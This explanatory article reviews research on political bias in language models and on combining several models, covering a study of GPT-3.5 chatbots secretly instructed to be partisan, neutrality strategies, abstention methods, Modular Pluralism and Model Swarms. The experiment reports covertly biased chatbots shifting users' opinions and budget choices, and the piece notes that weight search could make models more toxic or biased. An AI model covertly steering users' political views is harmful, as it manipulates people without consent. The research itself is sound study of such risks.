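*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Feng helped design, led by Jillian Fisher, a statistician at the University of Washington. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants did not learn until the end that the chatbot might be biased.

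Participants gave their views on two obscure topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more supportive than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot became less supportive. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral chatbot had already moved people in a liberal direction on these topics, which may have left little room for the liberal one to move them further.

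Participants also played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Their allocations changed a lot for chatbot conversations that averaged about five messages. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

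Only 54% of people who used a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and noticing it didn't measurably protect them. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed slightly less affected, but the evidence for that is weak. The experiment measured opinions only straight afterwards, and its chatbots were instructed to be partisan. Its results are therefore better evidence of what someone could do with a chatbot on purpose than of the effects of an ordinary chatbot's milder leanings.

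### Is neutrality possible?

In the position paper, presented at ICML 2025, Fisher and colleagues extend the 2023 conclusion by arguing that complete political neutrality is impossible in principle. A moderate view is still a political view, and declining to take a position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. Neutrality is also hard to engineer, because the training text and the people who rate a model's answers both introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular question.

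They concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. They also think getting closer to neutrality is worthwhile and propose eight ways to do so. Four apply to single answers, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems in use.

| Approach | What it means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Can withhold useful information |
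| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering directly | Can confuse or frustrate users |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Label a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat users and comparable topics alike | Rules out useful personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | Match each user's own leaning | Can reinforce existing beliefs |
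| System transparency | Publish a system's known biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Have many systems with different biases | Users may face conflicting answers |

In Fisher's own experiment, people who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, which makes the two transparency options look weaker. The paper acknowledges this but still recommends a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources.

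Diversity is the option closest to Feng's other work, and the paper defines it as

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big) > k,$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the answer of model $i$ to question $x$, $n$ is the number of models, and $k$ is a chosen threshold. In words, the answers must differ by more than a certain amount. This is a loose standard, since two models at opposite extremes could meet it with nothing in between. It also leaves users to find and compare the models themselves, unless someone builds a system that does it for them.

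## What is model collaboration, and why does he argue for it?

Much of Feng's PhD work has been on model collaboration, which means building systems that combine several models. The partisan ensemble in his 2023 study was an early, simple example.

Feng told the Allen School that he wants "everyone everywhere" to have a say in AI, whether they contribute data, models or written feedback. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the full argument.

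### The case against a single model

The paper's main claim is that one general-purpose model under-represents the world's data, skills and people.

A model learns from a snapshot of text that soon goes out of date. Developers should leave out private and copyrighted documents, even though a particular user may need exactly those, and text in major languages crowds out small languages and dialects. In November 2024, a different model led each of three well-known rankings. Their makers have since replaced those models, and the example shows that no model was best at everything, but not that a group would have done better. Feng also argues that a few fairly similar teams, mostly at large companies, decide how to build the leading models, and that most users have no influence over them.

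Feng and his co-authors see three problems with improving a single model instead: retraining is expensive, fine-tuning a model on one skill can damage others, and a model given extra documents may not use them properly. They acknowledge that people could collaborate on one model, for instance by pooling their data, but think sharing finished models is more natural because people already do it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 1,261,059 of them in January 2025.

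The argument about people seems the most distinctive of the three, because better training might fill a single model's gaps in data and skills but wouldn't give outsiders any control. It is also the hardest to put into practice. Feng and colleagues admit that most people can't train a model, especially those AI already serves badly. They suggest software that would turn a few sentences of feedback into a new component model. They also acknowledge that industry had made little use of these methods by early 2025.

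The paper sorts the methods by what the models exchange:

| Level | How the models collaborate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| API | A router picks which model answers | Only the chosen model contributes |
| Text | Models read and respond to each other's writing | Errors can spread, and running several models costs more |
| Logit | The system combines their predictions of the next word | Models usually need the same vocabulary |
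| Weight | The system merges the models' weights | Models usually need the same architecture |

### Filling gaps in knowledge

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already explored the idea of many contributors in *Knowledge Card*. They trained 25 small models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on separate sources such as news, social media and knowledge graphs. Each "knowledge card" can write background passages for a much larger model, whose weights stay unchanged. Anyone could in principle add or remove a card.

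In the simpler version, every card writes passages about the question. The system keeps the most relevant ones, shortens them, checks them against retrieved documents and gives the large model those that pass. The document check can't be too strict, because older sources may not support a true statement about recent events. In the other version, the large model first decides whether it needs help and then which card to use.

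With the second version, OpenAI's Codex scored 72.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up from 68.3% on its own. Much of that gain may come from having any background text, since a rival method in which a language model writes its own passages reached 71.9%. The result on recent news is stronger. Codex's training data ended before the 2022 US midterm elections, and adding a single card trained on election coverage beat every other method on questions about the elections by at least 55.6%. This is a good use for a small model because nobody has to retrain the large one.

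### Declining to answer

Models still have gaps after knowledge is added, and they often answer confidently anyway. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which won Feng his second ACL prize, uses other models to find these gaps. Many earlier methods ask a model to judge its own answer, which is unreliable because a model tends to favour what it has just written.

Their first method, Cooperate, works like peer review. Several models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model uses the comments to decide whether to accept the answer. The reviewers can also be copies of the same model, each prompted to be an expert in a different field.

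The other method, Compete, tests whether a model keeps its answer when other models present a conflicting one. For example, one model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Another writes a passage in favour of Sydney, and the first model answers again after reading it. If its answer changes in most such trials, the system abstains.

The researchers tested three models on four datasets. In nine of the 12 combinations, one of their methods had the highest accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 19.3% in abstain accuracy, which measures how often the system was right to answer or decline.

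Compete can make a model very cautious. On MMLU, ChatGPT using Compete was right on 94.7% of the questions it answered, but the paper's other figures imply that it answered only about a third of all the questions. It declined another 38% or so that it would have got right. A simpler method, which has the model answer several times and checks whether the answers agree, let it answer about 80% of the questions with 76.6% accuracy. Compete is the better choice where a wrong answer does real harm, but a general assistant that declined this often would irritate its users.

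The paper also reports a fairness problem. When the researchers asked about elections held after the models' training data ended, the models were less likely to abstain when the elections were in Africa or Asia.

### Reflecting different values

*Modular Pluralism* is closest to Feng's work on politics. Developers usually align a model, or train it to follow human values and intentions, using many people's pooled preferences. The model's values then tend towards an average that may represent few of those people well. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to make models reflect the differing values of many groups.

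*Modular Pluralism* (2024) pairs a large model with six smaller "community models". By default, these are copies of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and Reddit collections from the 2023 study. The large model can be a closed commercial one, as long as users can see the probabilities it assigns to words.

The system has three modes. Take the question of whether to shut down 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for offensive posts:

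- **Overton:** Every community model comments, and the large model summarises the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable:** The user asks for an answer that reflects a particular value or group, such as free speech. The large model picks the comment that fits best and bases its answer on that.
- **Distributional:** The large model answers once for each comment, and the system averages the results according to the size of each community.

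The rule for the third mode is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the set of probabilities the large model gives to the possible answers after reading comment $i$, $k$ is the number of communities, and $w_i$ is community $i$'s share of the population. If three communities make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a country, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 for "yes", the final probability is $0.32 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.54$. The aim is to match how opinion is divided, not to settle the question.

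All three modes improved on the alternatives. In Overton mode, the summaries covered more of the relevant values than the best alternative did, by 27.8% with one large model and 50.3% with another. In a test of steerable mode, ChatGPT judged whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. It was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% when the researchers only told it to consider diverse values.

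In distributional mode, the answers moved closer to national survey results, by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. This difference is not surprising, since the community models had learned mostly from American text. When the researchers added one model trained on texts about African or Asian culture, the answers moved another 5% to 7% closer to surveys from those regions, without getting worse elsewhere. This is probably the paper's best evidence for building a system from separate parts, because it shows that one can fix a particular gap without retraining everything.

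The large model still has a lot of influence over the final answer. On average, that answer reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of them supplied. The "communities" are also collections of text that researchers chose, and no actual community had a say in how its model turned out.

Other researchers have started to use the method. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses it as one of the baselines for evaluating a new system.

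### Searching for better weights

*Model Swarms* combines the models themselves instead of their answers. It adapts particle swarm optimisation, a technique from 1995. It treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Similar models are close together, and moving a point changes the model.

The search works as follows:

1. Start with ten fine-tuned models and blend random pairs to make a swarm of 20.
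2. Score each model on the task, using about 200 examples.
3. Give each model a velocity, which is a direction and distance to move.
4. Move every model, score it again and update its velocity.
5. Stop after 50 rounds, or earlier if the best score stops improving, and keep the best model found at any point.

The update rule is

$$v_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{C}\Big[r_v\phi_v v_i + r_p\phi_p(p_i - x_i) + r_g\phi_g(g - x_i) - r_w\phi_w(g_w - x_i)\Big], \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \lambda v_i.$$

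Here $x_i$ is the model's current position, $v_i$ is its velocity, and $p_i$ is the best position it has reached so far, while $g$ and $g_w$ are the best and worst positions that any model has reached. The four terms keep the model moving in its old direction, pull it towards its own best position and the swarm's best, and push it away from the worst. Each $\phi$ sets the strength of one term, and each $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes the search less predictable. $C$ is the sum of the four $r\phi$ products, so the new velocity is a weighted average. The step length, $\lambda$, shrinks over time.

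For example, a model with a single weight might be at position 2 with velocity 1. Its own best position is 3, the swarm's best is 6 and the swarm's worst is 0. If all four $r\phi$ products are equal, the new velocity is $(1 + 1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2$. With a step length of 0.5, the model moves from 2 to 3.

Feng and colleagues compared Model Swarms with 12 other ways of combining models. It came first on all nine single-task datasets, beating the next-best method by an average of 13.3%. The lead was largest on reasoning (21.0%) and smallest on knowledge (4.9%). This makes sense, because moving weights around can't easily teach a model facts that none of the originals learned. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Model Swarms scored 45.9%, compared with 23.7% for the best of the original models and 14.3% for a single model trained on all ten sets of data together. The 14.3% result supports Feng's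 doubts about pooling data, at least for small models.

The eventual winner had started in the bottom half of the swarm 56.9% of the time, so discarding weak models early would be a mistake. Variety also seemed to matter, since results generally improved as the number of different models rose from two to five to ten. Swarms that started from ten different models did 35.3% better than those that started from ten copies of one, but this is weaker evidence because with identical models every difference in the update rule is zero, so the search can't move at all.

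The same flexibility makes misuse easy. The search can optimize for any score, and the paper warns that someone could use it to make a model more toxic or more politically biased.

In two later methods, models collaborate in other ways. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), two models answer the same prompt, the others judge which answer is better, and all of them learn from the result. Judgments from models that win these contests carry more weight. Feng is one of three equal first authors. The method came first or tied for first on 10 of 12 datasets, with an average gain of 7.0%, though its lead was statistically significant on only five. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), written with Tencent's Seattle lab, introduces Switch Generation, in which models take turns writing parts of one answer and a small trained model chooses which model goes next.

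### Do groups of models beat single ones?

Each of these papers tests its own method differently. In *MoCo*, released in January 2026, Feng and colleagues ran most of their library's 26 methods on the same 11 datasets. They used two groups of models, one made up of three specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and the other of three general-purpose models from different developers.

Collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings, and the most effective methods beat it by up to 25.8%. The table shows average scores for some of the methods (higher is better).

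| Method | Specialised models | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Model Swarms | 0.729 | needs a shared architecture |
| Sparta Alignment | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| LLM Blender (ranks and merges answers) | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Prompt routing (a model picks who answers) | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Switch Generation | 0.493 | 0.625 |
| Knowledge Card | 0.471 | 0.534 |
| Feedback between models | 0.415 | 0.475 |

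The two best methods for specialised models are Feng's own, so the results call for some caution. Both methods also adapt the models' weights, and Model Swarms does so using examples from each task. A single model fine-tuned on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison than one used without further training. About half of Model Swarms' lead over the best single model comes from instruction following, where another AI model graded the answers.

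However, two methods based on his own work, Knowledge Card and a feedback method from the abstention paper, did worse than the best single model in both groups. MoCo uses adapted versions of these methods, so the scores don't refute the original results. Its Knowledge Card, for example, gets background knowledge from whichever models are in the group instead of from 25 purpose-built specialist models.

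Other experiments in the paper are more encouraging. The groups solved an average of 18.5% of the problems that none of their members could solve alone. Results also improved as the researchers went from two models to 16. Eight different models did better than eight copies of one, which supports the claim that variety helps, not just extra computing. But the choice of models can matter a great deal. In one test, the researchers left out each of five debating models in turn, and the maths score ranged from 72.9% to 87.2%.

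MoCo's biggest limitation is that it compares each group of models with the group's own best member, and all the models in the main tests had about 7 or 8 billion weights. It doesn't show that a group of small models can match one much larger model that costs the same to run, which is the comparison that matters most for Feng's case against relying on a single large model.

### The cost of running several models

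Collaboration can take a lot of computing. MoCo estimates that three models revising their answers over three rounds need about nine times as much computing as one model answering once. Model Swarms produces a single model, which avoids this extra computing in use, but a full search of 50 rounds has to score up to 1,000 versions first.

Feng's main solution is to train individual models on what the group produces, a process called distillation. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop*, a February 2026 paper, he and his colleagues have several models answer a set of questions together, then train each model separately on the group's answers. The improved models collaborate again, and the cycle runs three times. Afterwards, one can use a single model at the normal cost.

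Across 15 tasks, the single models improved by an average of 8.0% and the groups by 14.9%. The 14.9% compares each group with itself before training, not with a single model, and some groups had low scores to begin with. On one set of science questions, the specialised models averaged 81.7% alone but 68.9% when they debated. Training raised the debating group's score to at most 73.8%, still below the models' average alone.

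*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* reports an earlier test with Switch Generation, in which a single model trained on the group's output kept 57.5% of the gains at a quarter of the running cost.

Distillation also gives up part of what Feng wants from collaboration. Once a single model has absorbed everyone's contributions, nobody can take one out by removing a component. Training all the models on the same answers may also make them more alike. The researchers tried to limit this by mixing in each model's own answers, which worked better than training on the group's answers alone.

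### Who contributes, and can users trust them?

So far, researchers have chosen or trained nearly all the models in these experiments. MoCo's test with up to 16 models comes closest to the open system that Feng describes, because it used models that separate research projects had already released. Even then, the researchers had to convert the models to a common architecture before merging their weights.

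If anyone can contribute a model, people with bad intentions can too. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful groups could add their own models, and both *MoCo* and the February 2026 paper leave protection against malicious models to future work. The danger may be greater with distillation, since a bad model's influence could spread to all the others and remain after that model is removed.

The position paper is about who gets to shape AI, and it treats wider participation almost entirely as a benefit. But when strangers can add to a system, deciding who gets to shape it includes deciding whom to keep out. The paper does not discuss catastrophic AI risk or regulation.
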